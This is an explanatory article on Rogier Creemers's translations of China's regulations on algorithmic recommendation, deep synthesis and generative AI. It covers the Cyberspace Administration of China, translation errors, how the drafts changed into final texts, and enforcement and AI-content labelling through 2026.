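# Rogier Creemers on China's Rules for Algorithms, Deep Synthesis and Generative AI

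## Creemers, DigiChina and how Chinese technology rules are made

Rogier Creemers is an assistant professor of modern Chinese studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands, where he works on Chinese law and policy for digital technology. Between 2021 and 2023 he translated, alone or with others, the drafts of three Chinese regulations on artificial intelligence. The first covers algorithmic recommendation, the Chinese legal term for algorithms that supply information to users by generating, personalising, ranking, filtering or dispatching. The second covers deep synthesis, the use of algorithms to generate or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. The third covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or code. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted all three, which came into force in March 2022, January 2023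 and August 2023.

Creemers came to the subject through media policy. According to his Leiden University staff profile, *Rogier Creemers*, he has a background in Chinese studies and international relations and a doctorate in law from Maastricht University, where he wrote his 2012 thesis on audiovisual piracy and media control in China. He later worked on propaganda, internet governance, cybersecurity and data protection. In 2017 he won a grant from the Dutch research council for "The Smart State", a project on how the Chinese government uses data to govern more effectively. The Dutch foreign ministry funded another project he directed, on China and global cybersecurity, which Leiden Asia Centre's *Rogier Creemers* dates to 2019–2023.

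His translations of the AI rules appeared on DigiChina, a project he co-founded with Stanford University and the American think tank New America. DigiChina's English version of the algorithm rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), is dated 27 August 2021, the day the CAC released the Chinese text. DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) has the same date and contains comments by three specialists, including Creemers. They were commenting on a draft, which the CAC changed before it became binding.

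### A content regulator that writes AI rules

Smith and Logan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recount that more than 20 agencies, including even the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau, have been involved in the Chinese internet since the country went online in 1994. The CAC grew out of attempts to bring order to this. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley, in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), traces it to May 2011, when the State Council (China's cabinet) set up a State Internet Information Office within the propaganda system. In early 2014 the Communist Party merged that office with the staff of a new leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping. In *Cyber China*, Creemers (2017) described the changes of Xi's first two years as a thorough reconfiguration that centralised internet governance.

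On 26 August 2014, the State Council issued a short notice giving the reorganised office legal authority over online information content nationwide. China Justice Observer's *Notice on Authorizing the Cyberspace Administration of China to Take Charge* (2014) contains the Chinese text. Creemers translated this notice too, for his blog China Copyright and Media, and DigiChina later imported the translation as *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014). The office kept its Chinese name and took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

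Creemers touched on how the CAC's mandate over content came to cover algorithms in *In a League of Its Own*, an interview with Kuo (2023) for the magazine The Diplomat. He said the CAC has regulatory power over online content, "which it has taken to include AI content recommendation and generation". On this account, the agency stretched its existing remit. The titles of the first two regulations fit that reading, since both name "Internet information services" as what they regulate.

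Later laws added to the CAC's powers. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law made it the coordinator of cybersecurity work across government, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, gave it a leading role in those fields. But Horsley found it unclear whether the CAC could make rules on its own, except on online content and the transfer of data abroad.

Since 2018 the State Council has described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates: a state regulator and, with the same leadership, the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. Creemers told Kuo that this gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry and a direct line to the top leadership. But he also called its data export rules "excessively onerous", and said that years of turf conflict with the Ministry of Public Security had delayed data protection regulation. He added that the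 central office mainly writes rules and leaves most enforcement to local offices, which vary in competence.

Horsley worried more about accountability. The CAC does not publish its budget or internal structure, and it is unclear whether a company could sue it. In 2019 a court held that the CAC's Harbin branch was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but in a Shanghai case the following year the local branch apparently did not contest its status as a defendant.

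Horsley and Creemers then wrote a chapter on the CAC for a 2023 book that Creemers co-edited. In *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, a review of that book for The China Quarterly, Zhang calls the chapter the first in-depth academic analysis of the CAC. According to Zhang, Horsley and Creemers attribute the CAC's rapid rise to resources from the central Party-state, the spread of online content and the need to protect users' data. Zhang doubts that the CAC has in practice overtaken the Central Propaganda Department or the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. That doubt is compatible with Creemers's remark to Kuo that the CAC is "arguably in a league of its own", because he was comparing it with digital regulators in other countries, not with its rivals in Beijing.

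### Laws, regulations and rules

Chinese legislation comes in ranks. The national legislature passes laws, and the State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and regulators issue departmental rules, which bind companies and individuals but yield to laws and administrative regulations if they conflict. Notices and opinions rank lower still, and agencies cannot enforce them as law.

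All three AI regulations are departmental rules, which rank below laws and administrative regulations, and their wording reflects this. Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, in the English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), defers to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise. Article 32 refers regulators to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules" for handling certain violations. The fines in Article 31, at most 100,000 yuan, apply only where laws and administrative regulations set no penalty. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022, it relied on the three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

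You can't reliably tell a Chinese rule's legal rank from its title. Documents called "provisions" or "measures" can be departmental rules, but a State Council regulation on internet information services also has "measures" (办法) in its Chinese title. The translation of the algorithm provisions gives that title as "Internet Information Service Management Rules", so an English reader could rank the regulation one level too low.

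Horsley raised the harder question of whether the CAC's rules are departmental rules at all. Agencies of the State Council issue departmental rules, and since 2018 the CAC has formally belonged to the Party's Central Committee. The Personal Information Protection Law also refers to CAC provisions where one would expect the usual term for departmental rules. The doubt probably matters little for the AI regulations. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the deep synthesis text as a departmental rule, and ordinary ministries, whose rule-making power nobody questions, issued the final versions of all three regulations jointly with the CAC.

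### From draft to binding rule

Before a rule becomes final, the regulator normally publishes a draft so that companies and the public can comment. They usually have 30 days, although Horsley found that the CAC sometimes allowed less. The CAC collects comments directly and through a Ministry of Justice platform. Unlike many regulators, it does not publish an annual list of the rules it plans to write, so the draft may be the first detailed notice a company gets.

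Much of the work on the deep synthesis rules came before the CAC published its draft for comment, as the agency explained in an attached note. In *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (Creemers, 2022), DigiChina reproduced the note in Chinese below the English text but did not translate it. The CAC first cited the report of the Party's 19th congress, on building up online content and governing the internet, and a Party plan for 2020–2025 that called for rules on algorithmic recommendation and deepfakes. Officials then visited companies, research institutes and universities, studied problems and regulation in China and abroad, and held a series of expert seminars before writing the draft. The CAC did not name the companies or the experts. It also presented the draft as a refinement of existing rules, including the algorithm provisions.

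The algorithm rules show the later steps. The comment period closed on 26 September 2021. The CAC adopted the revised text at an office meeting on 16 November, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) agreed to it. The order is dated 31 December and names the heads of all four agencies. The CAC published it on 4 January 2022, and DigiChina published an English version six days later.

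The drafts name the CAC as the main or only supervisor, while the final texts add other agencies. China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2023) lists three issuing bodies for the deep synthesis rules, and seven bodies issued the generative AI measures.

The translators also vary. Toner, Creemers and Webster translated the algorithm draft, and Creemers revised the translation to match the final text. He translated the deep synthesis draft alone, with Webster as editor. He is one of four translators, credited in random order, of the generative AI draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). For the final deep synthesis rules, DigiChina refers readers to another project, China Law Translate. That project also translated the version of the final generative AI measures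 that appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | Algorithmic recommendation | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Final text | 31 December 2021 (published 4 January 2022) | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
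| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Issuing bodies | CAC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | CAC, MIIT, MPS | CAC, MIIT, MPS, the planning agency, the education and science ministries, the broadcasting regulator |
| Draft translated by | Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster | Rogier Creemers | Seaton Huang, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza, Rogier Creemers |
| Final text translated by | Creemers, revising the draft translation; separately, China Law Translate | China Law Translate | China Law Translate |

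### What the English wording hides

Article 7 of the algorithm rules and Article 7 of the deep synthesis draft place the same kind of duty on companies, using the same Chinese term, 主体责任 (*zhuti zeren*). *Zeren* means responsibility, and *zhuti* can mean the main part of something or the subject that holds a right or a duty. The English text of the algorithm rules has "primary responsibility for algorithmic security", but in the deep synthesis draft Creemers wrote "entity responsibility for information security". He didn't explain this choice, although in the same article he printed the Chinese for another awkward phrase, 机制机理, which he translated as "mechanism and logic". The English text of the algorithm rules has only "mechanism" for that phrase.

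Each translation has a drawback. "Primary" makes a reader wonder who holds the secondary responsibility. "Entity" is closer to the legal sense of *zhuti*, the organisation that has to answer, but is unnatural in English. The CAC's note clarifies the meaning by grouping Articles 7 to 12 of the draft under this term. Those articles range from checks on users' real identities, through the review of inputs and outputs, to training data. The term therefore covers most of what a provider must do to operate lawfully. Someone who searches the two DigiChina translations for a single English phrase will miss that both rules are based on it.

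In the translation, Article 12 of the algorithm rules encourages providers to use "content de-weighting" and "scattering interventions". The first term looks like a mistranslation of 内容去重, whose last character can be read as *zhòng*, "weight", or *chóng*, "again". With the second reading, 去重 is the ordinary computing term for removing duplicates. That meaning also fits with "scattering", which means breaking up runs of similar items in a feed. An apparently machine-made English version of the official page, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), has "content deduplication", which is almost certainly right.

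The slip changes the meaning, because "de-weighting" suggests that the state wants platforms to push certain content down the rankings, whereas "de-duplication" concerns feeds that repeatedly show people the same thing. The error was already in the August 2021 translation, when Article 12 was compulsory and a breach could bring a fine, and Creemers did not correct it in his revision. By then the CAC had changed the article so that it only encouraged the practice and carried no penalty, which limits the harm.

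A less conspicuous error in Article 3 affects who enforces the rules. In the Chinese text, the local telecommunications, police and market authorities share supervision within each region with the local CAC offices. Toner and colleagues' English version keeps the local CAC offices but refers instead to "State Council" departments, which are part of the central government, so anyone relying on it would miss the other local authorities.

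The change of translators can also mislead English readers of the deep synthesis rules, who usually have Creemers's translation of the draft and China Law Translate's translation of the final text to compare. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) reproduces the latter, in which "entity responsibility" has become "primary responsibility" and "unlawful and harmful" information has become "illegal and negative". These differences come from the translators' habits with the same Chinese words, though they can look like amendments. The regulators did, however, add MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security as supervisors in Article 3.

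## The algorithm recommendation rules, 2021–2022

The algorithm provisions cover video feeds, search engines, online shops and the systems that send orders to delivery riders. A single company may therefore have duties to its customers, its workers and the Party. The provisions are still in force. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation for the law firm Han Kun, lists them first among the current rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

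### What companies must do

Article 6, in Toner and colleagues' English translation, requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content that fits its line. Article 11 applies this to the most visible parts of a service, such as front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows. Article 14, however, forbids companies to manipulate rankings or hot searches to influence public opinion. A platform must therefore favour approved content in its hot search list, but may not adjust the list for its own purposes.

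Article 17 requires a company either to let people use the service without being targeted on their personal characteristics or to give them a convenient way to switch recommendations off. A video app can therefore comply by offering a feed that is the same for everyone, even if users can't switch it off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the company uses to target them. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the company has to explain it and bear any legal liability.

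Article 20 requires companies that dispatch work to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to design their systems for allocating orders, calculating pay and setting hours accordingly. The article contains no figures, such as a minimum delivery time. Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated" prices and terms based on a customer's preferences or buying habits, but does not define "unreasonable".

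The practice behind Article 21 is nicknamed 大数据杀熟 in Chinese, which Creemers translated as "using big data to kill the mature" in *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms*, a China Media Project interview (Schoenmakers, 2021). The last character can mean "ripe", but here it means people one knows, so the phrase describes fleecing regular customers. The China analyst Paul Triolo, who commented on the draft for DigiChina alongside Creemers, wrote that platforms also charged more to people with expensive phones.

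### How a short-video app files its algorithm

A company whose app chooses the next video for each user, for example, has to file the algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could sway opinion or prompt people to act together. The provisions do not define this test further, but a company would struggle to argue that the test excludes an app on which anyone can publish videos to a mass audience.

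Within 10 working days of launch, the company enters its name, the type of algorithm and what the service does in the CAC's online filing system. It also submits the text it proposes to make public and a report assessing its own algorithm. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the filing or, if the materials are incomplete, to refuse and explain why. The app could therefore run for eight weeks before it has a number. The company must then display the number prominently, with a link to the published information.

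The company has 10 working days to report any later change to these details, and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the app. If the company used false materials to obtain the filing, the CAC cancels the filing and, in serious cases, can impose a fine.

On paper this is registration rather than licensing, since the company does not have to wait for approval and can be refused only for incomplete paperwork. But Article 27 also requires a security assessment, a review of the risks the service poses. The article leaves the procedure to other state regulations and sets no deadline of its own. Under Article 28 regulators can carry out assessments themselves, order corrections and demand technical help and data from the company.

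Article 23 provides for a wider grading system, in which regulators are to classify companies by their influence on public opinion, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. The provisions do not define the grades or the consequences of each. Only the public opinion test has immediate consequences in the text itself.

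### What changed after the draft

Article 10 of the draft barred companies from setting up "discriminatory or biased user tags". The CAC removed that ban, and the final article only bars companies from turning unlawful or harmful keywords into tags and recommending content based on them. Article 4 still contains a general principle of fairness, and Article 21 covers prices. But a platform that showed certain job adverts only to users it had tagged as men would not breach any specific ban on discriminatory tags.

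Other changes went in both directions, as a comparison of the final text with DigiChina's translation of the draft shows:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| User tags | Users can choose, revise or delete them | Users can choose or delete those aimed at their personal characteristics |
| Algorithms with a major effect on users | Users have a right to demand an explanation and a remedy | Companies must explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
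| Workers | General duty to protect their rights | Pay, rest and holidays named |
| Older people | No separate article | Suitable services and action against fraud |
| News | No separate article | Permit required; no fake news; only state-approved sources |
| Competition | No favouring of a company's own services | No unreasonable restrictions on other providers or monopolistic acts |
| Updating a filing | 5 working days | 10 working days |
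| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |

The CAC also changed which breaches carry a fine. The draft allowed fines for companies that failed to promote mainstream values in prominent places, but not for those that failed to provide an off switch. The final text reverses this. For breaches of the articles on mainstream values, workers and price discrimination, regulators must rely on penalties in other laws and rules.

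### Creemers's reading

Creemers commented on the draft in August and September 2021, so his references to Articles 17 and 18, on workers and prices, correspond to Articles 20 and 21 of the final text. On DigiChina he argued that the rules extended content control beyond censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which supplies official content, to the question of which content people see first. He thought the internet had made this necessary because selection matters more when information is abundant.

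This describes Article 11 well, though Creemers overstated its novelty when he wrote that the CAC had not explicitly addressed the matter before. The CAC's 2019 rules on the online "content ecology" had already encouraged platforms to favour approved material on front pages and in hot searches. In a February 2023 article for The Wire China, Creemers himself called the controls on algorithms "merely the latest in a long series of rules" on online information.

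Creemers told Schoenmakers that propaganda officials were already instructing media organisations, often by phone, on what to prioritise, and that in his view the rules gave this practice a legal basis. He said the Party under Xi Jinping wants to govern through law to centralise power and discipline the bureaucracy, not to constrain the state. (The rules do not cover the government's own algorithms.) He also said there was now "a clear and non-negotiable process" for intervention. The text of the rules supports the claim about a legal basis better than the claim about a process. Article 11 obliges platforms to promote certain content and to have a mechanism for manual intervention, but no article specifies which officials may request what, or how.

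Creemers also thought the rules showed a paternalistic attitude to the morality of online services that was largely absent in Europe and the United States. The clearest example is Article 8, which forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. He told Schoenmakers that this article also had an economic reason, because the government wants people to spend more but worries about the debts they run up through the lending arms of Alibaba and Tencent.

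Creemers compared the draft's grading of algorithms with the Multi-Level Protection System, under which China classifies important networks by the protection they need, and with the categories in the Data Security Law. This was a fair reading of what the drafters intended. The final text kept the criteria but left the grades to be worked out later.

Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more concerned with whether the rules could work. She wrote on DigiChina that tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, chooses videos, and that what people watch and for how long matters at least as much. It was unclear how the company could show users such data concisely, even if it wanted to. TikTok users could already download their data, but it came as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. Toner also doubted that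 users could get useful explanations, because the techniques for explaining algorithms were immature. She expected that their only real option would be to turn personalisation off, and that few would, because the recommendations are why people enjoy the app.

The final text does not remove these difficulties. A company can let users delete the tags "sports" and "cooking" and still use their viewing history to choose which videos to show them.

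Triolo traced the rules to the largely unregulated growth of Alibaba and Tencent, whose predatory practices had provoked a backlash, and to Xi's message that technology companies should benefit society as well as make profits. He described a confident Beijing deciding to set the rules of the digital economy. Creemers agreed that the platforms had become too powerful, but he told Schoenmakers that separate agencies had their own reasons to act, including bigger budgets and more prestige, and that if one ministry moved, the others did not want to be seen doing nothing.

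### The Great Rectification

Creemers called the wider campaign "The Great Rectification". In his view, its message to technology companies was that they were no longer special. *The Great Rectification* (Creemers 2023) dates the campaign to 2020–2022 and attributes six goals to it: managing macroeconomic risks, maintaining content control, addressing new social concerns, remedying market imbalances, mitigating foreign risks and supporting technological development.

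The algorithm provisions fit four of these fairly easily. Articles 6 and 11 serve content control, the articles on children, older people and workers respond to social concerns, and those on competition and pricing address market imbalances. The ban on encouraging excessive consumption relates to the worry about household debt. The provisions are harder to connect with foreign risks or technological development.

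Creemers explained in The Wire China why he preferred the term "rectification" to the more common "crackdown". "Crackdown" suggests a coordinated but temporary campaign, whereas he saw several authorities with different aims introducing permanent controls. The algorithm provisions have remained in place, which supports his view that the controls were permanent. He also thought the rectification had been costly, wiping about $1.5 trillion from the market value of Chinese platform companies.

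### Why the fines rose, and why they are still small

Creemers told Schoenmakers that the draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, was "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. He explained on DigiChina that since 1996 ministries could not set higher fines for business-related breaches of their own rules. But China had recently revised its Administrative Punishment Law, and he expected the limit to rise.

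The limit on fines set by ministries rose within three months, through the State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice of 15 November 2021 on applying the revised Administrative Penalty Law. Where no law or administrative regulation exists, ministries can now set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if a breach affects people's life and health or financial security and has harmful consequences. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. The CAC adopted the final algorithm provisions on 16 November, the day after the notice, with a maximum fine of exactly 100,000 yuan. The provisions do not cite the notice, but the amount and the date leave little doubt that the two are connected.

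Creemers was right that the limit would rise, but his complaint about the draft still applies to the final text. The CAC's fine on Didi under other laws was about 80,000 times the new maximum. Creemers had suggested that the CAC might get around the limit by fining a company for each infraction, and these fines would add up quickly if millions of customers were affected. Article 31 neither provides for this nor rules it out.

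Regulators can fine a company under Article 31 only if it refuses to correct a problem or commits a serious breach. They must then also order it to suspend information updates. For a short-video app, a few days without new videos would probably cost far more than 100,000 yuan.

### From rule to law

Creemers told Schoenmakers that the rules would enter legislation "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through a revision of the consumer protection law, and that the penalties could then be huge. In his experience, ministries often started with light penalties as a warning to companies, and a law followed. Under the State Council's notice, a ministry should similarly propose a law or administrative regulation when its fines have been in force for some time and need a firmer basis.

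Parts of the rules already had a basis in law. The Personal Information Protection Law also bans unreasonable price differences set by algorithms, as Creemers pointed out on DigiChina. He told Schoenmakers that a "2019 consumer protection law" let people switch off algorithmic services. He almost certainly meant the E-Commerce Law, which took effect in 2019, since China's consumer protection law dates from 1993. Article 18 of that law is narrower than his description. It requires sellers that tailor search results to a customer's interests or habits to also offer results that are not tailored.

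His prediction has come true only in part. A State Council regulation implementing the consumer protection law, in force since July 2024, forbids businesses to charge people different prices for the same product on the same terms without their knowledge. The regulation ranks above the algorithm provisions, but this rule covers only pricing.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Huanqiu's *新修订的网络安全法今起施行 加大对违法行为处罚力度* (2026) reports heavier penalties and the law's first provisions on AI. The new Article 20 supports research on algorithms and the building of data and computing infrastructure, but it does not require an off switch for recommendation algorithms, user control over tags or algorithm filing.

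Three drafts from July 2026 come closer to what Creemers expected:

- **Internet information services.** The CAC proposed expanding the State Council regulation on these services from 27 articles to 94. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft brings in duties on recommendation algorithms from separate rules. That would raise them by one legal rank, to an administrative regulation.
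- **E-commerce.** Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping E-Commerce Overhaul to Protect Gig Workers, Counter Foreign Curbs* (2026) describes a revision of nearly a quarter of the E-Commerce Law. In the draft text, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (2026), platforms would have to protect workers' rights, and the worst breaches could cost them up to 5% of the previous year's turnover. The draft leaves Article 18, on tailored search results, unchanged and does not list it among the articles that carry this fine.
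- **Online abuse.** A proposed law would make internet companies limit algorithmic recommendation of abusive content, with large fines for those that fail to police it, as Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) reported.

In *China Legal Update*, 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026) summarize the drafts and note that the e-commerce proposal could still change. Even if all three drafts become binding as written, the main duties on recommendation algorithms would be in an administrative regulation, with only particular duties in laws. Creemers was right about the direction, but these drafts appeared nearly five years after his interview.

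### Enforcement, 2022–2026

Large companies reacted to the off-switch requirement quickly but grudgingly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an article translated by the American think tank CSIS, a Chinese commentator described finding switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao when the provisions took effect in March 2022. But even as an IT professional, the commentator needed some time to find the switches in several major apps. The commentator suggested that China should require users' express permission before personalisation starts.

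The commentator also doubted that regulators could check whether companies really audited their algorithms. Illegal content on a platform is an obvious sign that its content review has failed, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm only show up in statistics covering many users over a long period.

In April 2022 the CAC announced a campaign, running until early December, to enforce the provisions. In its notice, translated by Webster (2022) as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, the CAC told local offices to have companies examine their own algorithms, to press them to file, and to set deadlines for corrections. Joint teams would inspect some companies on site, focusing on large platforms that could influence public opinion. The notice set no targets for inspections or filings. Two months after the campaign was due to end,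 Creemers wrote in The Wire China that the authorities had not made clear how they would oversee the mandatory registration of algorithms.

The emphasis later moved towards prices and working conditions. Caixin reported in January 2025 that economic pressure had exposed problems with competition between platforms, and that regulators were scrutinising their pricing, employment practices and algorithmic transparency. In the South China Morning Post article *Support or regulate?*, Zuo wrote that the authorities were voicing support for platform companies while tightening algorithm regulation.

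In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that it wanted to curb in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. On 3 February it held a meeting to push the trial forward, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms* (2026). By May, companies including Meituan, Taobao's instant shopping service, JD.com and Didi had introduced 63 measures in response, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

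Platforms largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries and allowed more flexible delivery times. Several promised not to allocate orders by a worker's gender or age, discrimination that the 2022 provisions do not specifically ban. Platforms also promised not to charge customers different prices for the same product on the same terms because of their browsing history or spending power. Article 21 had banned unreasonable price differences of this kind for four years, so the new promise suggests that the ban had not been enough.

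The CAC acknowledged that some platforms had corrected only selected problems and that others were reluctant to act before their competitors did. It said it would organise special inspections where necessary and penalise serious violations.

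## The deep synthesis and generative AI rules, 2022–2023

After the algorithm provisions, which deal with what content people see, the CAC's next rules covered deep synthesis, or content that software has produced or altered. In a note attached to the January 2022 draft, the agency complained of criminals who used the technology to damage people's reputations or impersonate them for fraud.

But the draft covered far more than deepfakes. Article 2 lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the text technologies, in DigiChina's translation, so the draft applied to chatbots ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulators kept the phrase in the final text, which they issued five days before that release.

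### Faces, voices and consent

Under the draft, a company with a face-swapping app had to verify its users' real identities and block unverified users from publishing through the service (Article 9). It had to review what users put in and what the app produced, and keep a database of features for recognising unlawful or harmful content (Article 10). Because the app edits faces, the company also had to carry out a security assessment (Article 11).

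Creemers's translation of Article 12 is misleading about who must get consent from a person whose face or voice a user edits. It says companies must "prompt deep synthesis service users and notify them and obtain separate consent" from that person, as if the company had to contact the person itself. The Chinese text only requires the company to prompt the user to notify the person and get consent, as China Law Translate's version of the final rules, in AGORA, makes clear. A company that displays a reminder therefore seems to have met this duty, even if the user ignores it.

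Articles 13 and 14 required two kinds of marking. Everything the app produced had to carry a technical mark that did not interfere with use and let the company trace the content. Several kinds of content also needed a noticeable label, such as a caption on a video with a swapped face or a spoken notice in a recording with an imitated voice. If a company found content without the required label, it had to stop distributing the content until it added one (Article 15). Every provider also had to file with the CAC by the same deadline as under the algorithm provisions.

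The final text is looser than the draft in some places and stricter in others. Companies must visibly label content only where it "might cause confusion or mislead the public", and they have to judge when that is. The regulators dropped the duty to stop distributing unlabelled content, but nobody may remove or hide a label. Filing now applies to services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities, and to the companies that supply their technology. The regulators also replaced the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan with references to the penalties in other laws. The duty to prompt users about consent now covers any editing of faces and voices, while the draft covered only "significant" editing functions.

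Creemers published little on these rules besides the translation. His remark in The Wire China about a long series of content rules also covered them.

### Labels since September 2025

The deep synthesis provisions did not specify what a label should look like. The CAC and other departments specified this in March 2025 in a set of labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, both in force since 1 September 2025. According to Bond and Ren's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, visible labels are still compulsory only for content that could mislead people, but all AI-generated content must carry a hidden label. The company writes this label into the file's metadata, recording that AI made the content, who produced it and a unique reference number.

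The standard sets specific requirements for visible labels. The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code.

Platforms that distribute content now have to look for labels too. If a video's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata contains no label, but the user says the video is AI-generated or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must warn viewers that the video is probably or possibly artificial. App stores have to check how the apps they list handle labelling.

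Content can still end up without a label. A user can ask for a copy with no visible label, and the company can then transfer the labelling duty to the user by contract, but must keep a record for six months. The hidden label is easily lost because a screenshot does not copy the file's metadata. A watermark in the picture itself would be harder to lose, but the measures only encourage companies to use one.

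Large companies complied quickly, at least on the surface. Zhipu AI's chatbot began displaying an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement in 2026, driven partly by labelling. In September 2026 the CAC said a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign also targeted false information, impersonation and harm to children, so these figures are a poor guide to how much AI content still circulates without a label.

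The labelling duty is also spreading to particular industries. AI-made micro-dramas (series of very short episodes) have needed a label in every episode since September 2026, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

In Kalavinka Advisors' interview *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, from about early 2024, Creemers said he expected requirements to clearly identify AI-generated content within the next decade. He was answering a question about policymakers in general, and China already had such a requirement in the rules whose draft he had translated.

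### Why the CAC wrote another set of rules

The CAC published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. The two overlap almost completely. In the DigiChina forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that the main difference in coverage was that the draft replaced "virtual scenes" with "code". He explained that the CAC had designed the earlier rules for faked sound and video. Those rules mentioned text, but the CAC had not written them with tens of millions of chatbot users in mind.

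This explains the draft's emphasis on truth. Article 4, in DigiChina's translation, required generated content to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out in the forum that language models learn patterns and cannot tell true statements from false ones. The article would have made every chatbot unlawful if applied literally.

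Under Article 5, a company was responsible for what its system generated as if it had produced the content itself, even when another business used the system through a programming interface. Toner, who was then also on OpenAI's board, found this appealingly simple but impractical, because a developer would be liable for a client's bad decisions, such as how to design an app or what to let its users do.

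The draft also required a company to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering any generative AI service to the public (Article 6). The company had to guarantee that its training data were accurate, objective and diverse and did not infringe intellectual property (Article 7). If the system produced forbidden content, the company had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a recurrence (Article 15).

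### What the final measures dropped

The final measures of July 2023 weakened nearly all of these duties, as a comparison with the text in AGORA shows:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use (Art. 2) | Services to the public; other research and use exempt (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy | Content must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective steps to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
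| Responsibility for output | Producer of the generated content (Art. 5) | Producer of "online information content" (Art. 9) |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities (Art. 17) |
| Training data | Company must ensure quality (Art. 7) | Effective steps to improve quality (Art. 7) |
| Users' identity | Real names required (Art. 9) | No such article; agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
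| Overreliance and addiction | Prevention for all users (Art. 10) | Prevention for minors (Art. 10) |
| Profiling users | Banned, unless other laws allow it (Art. 11) | No specific ban (Art. 11) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000–100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None; warnings, corrections and suspension (Art. 21) |

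Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Article 14 no longer sets a deadline for retraining, but it still lists retraining among the ways to correct illegal content, although Sun and Zeng write in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that companies now merely have to stop, remove and report such content. Real-name checks still apply to most chatbots because the deep synthesis provisions also cover these services.

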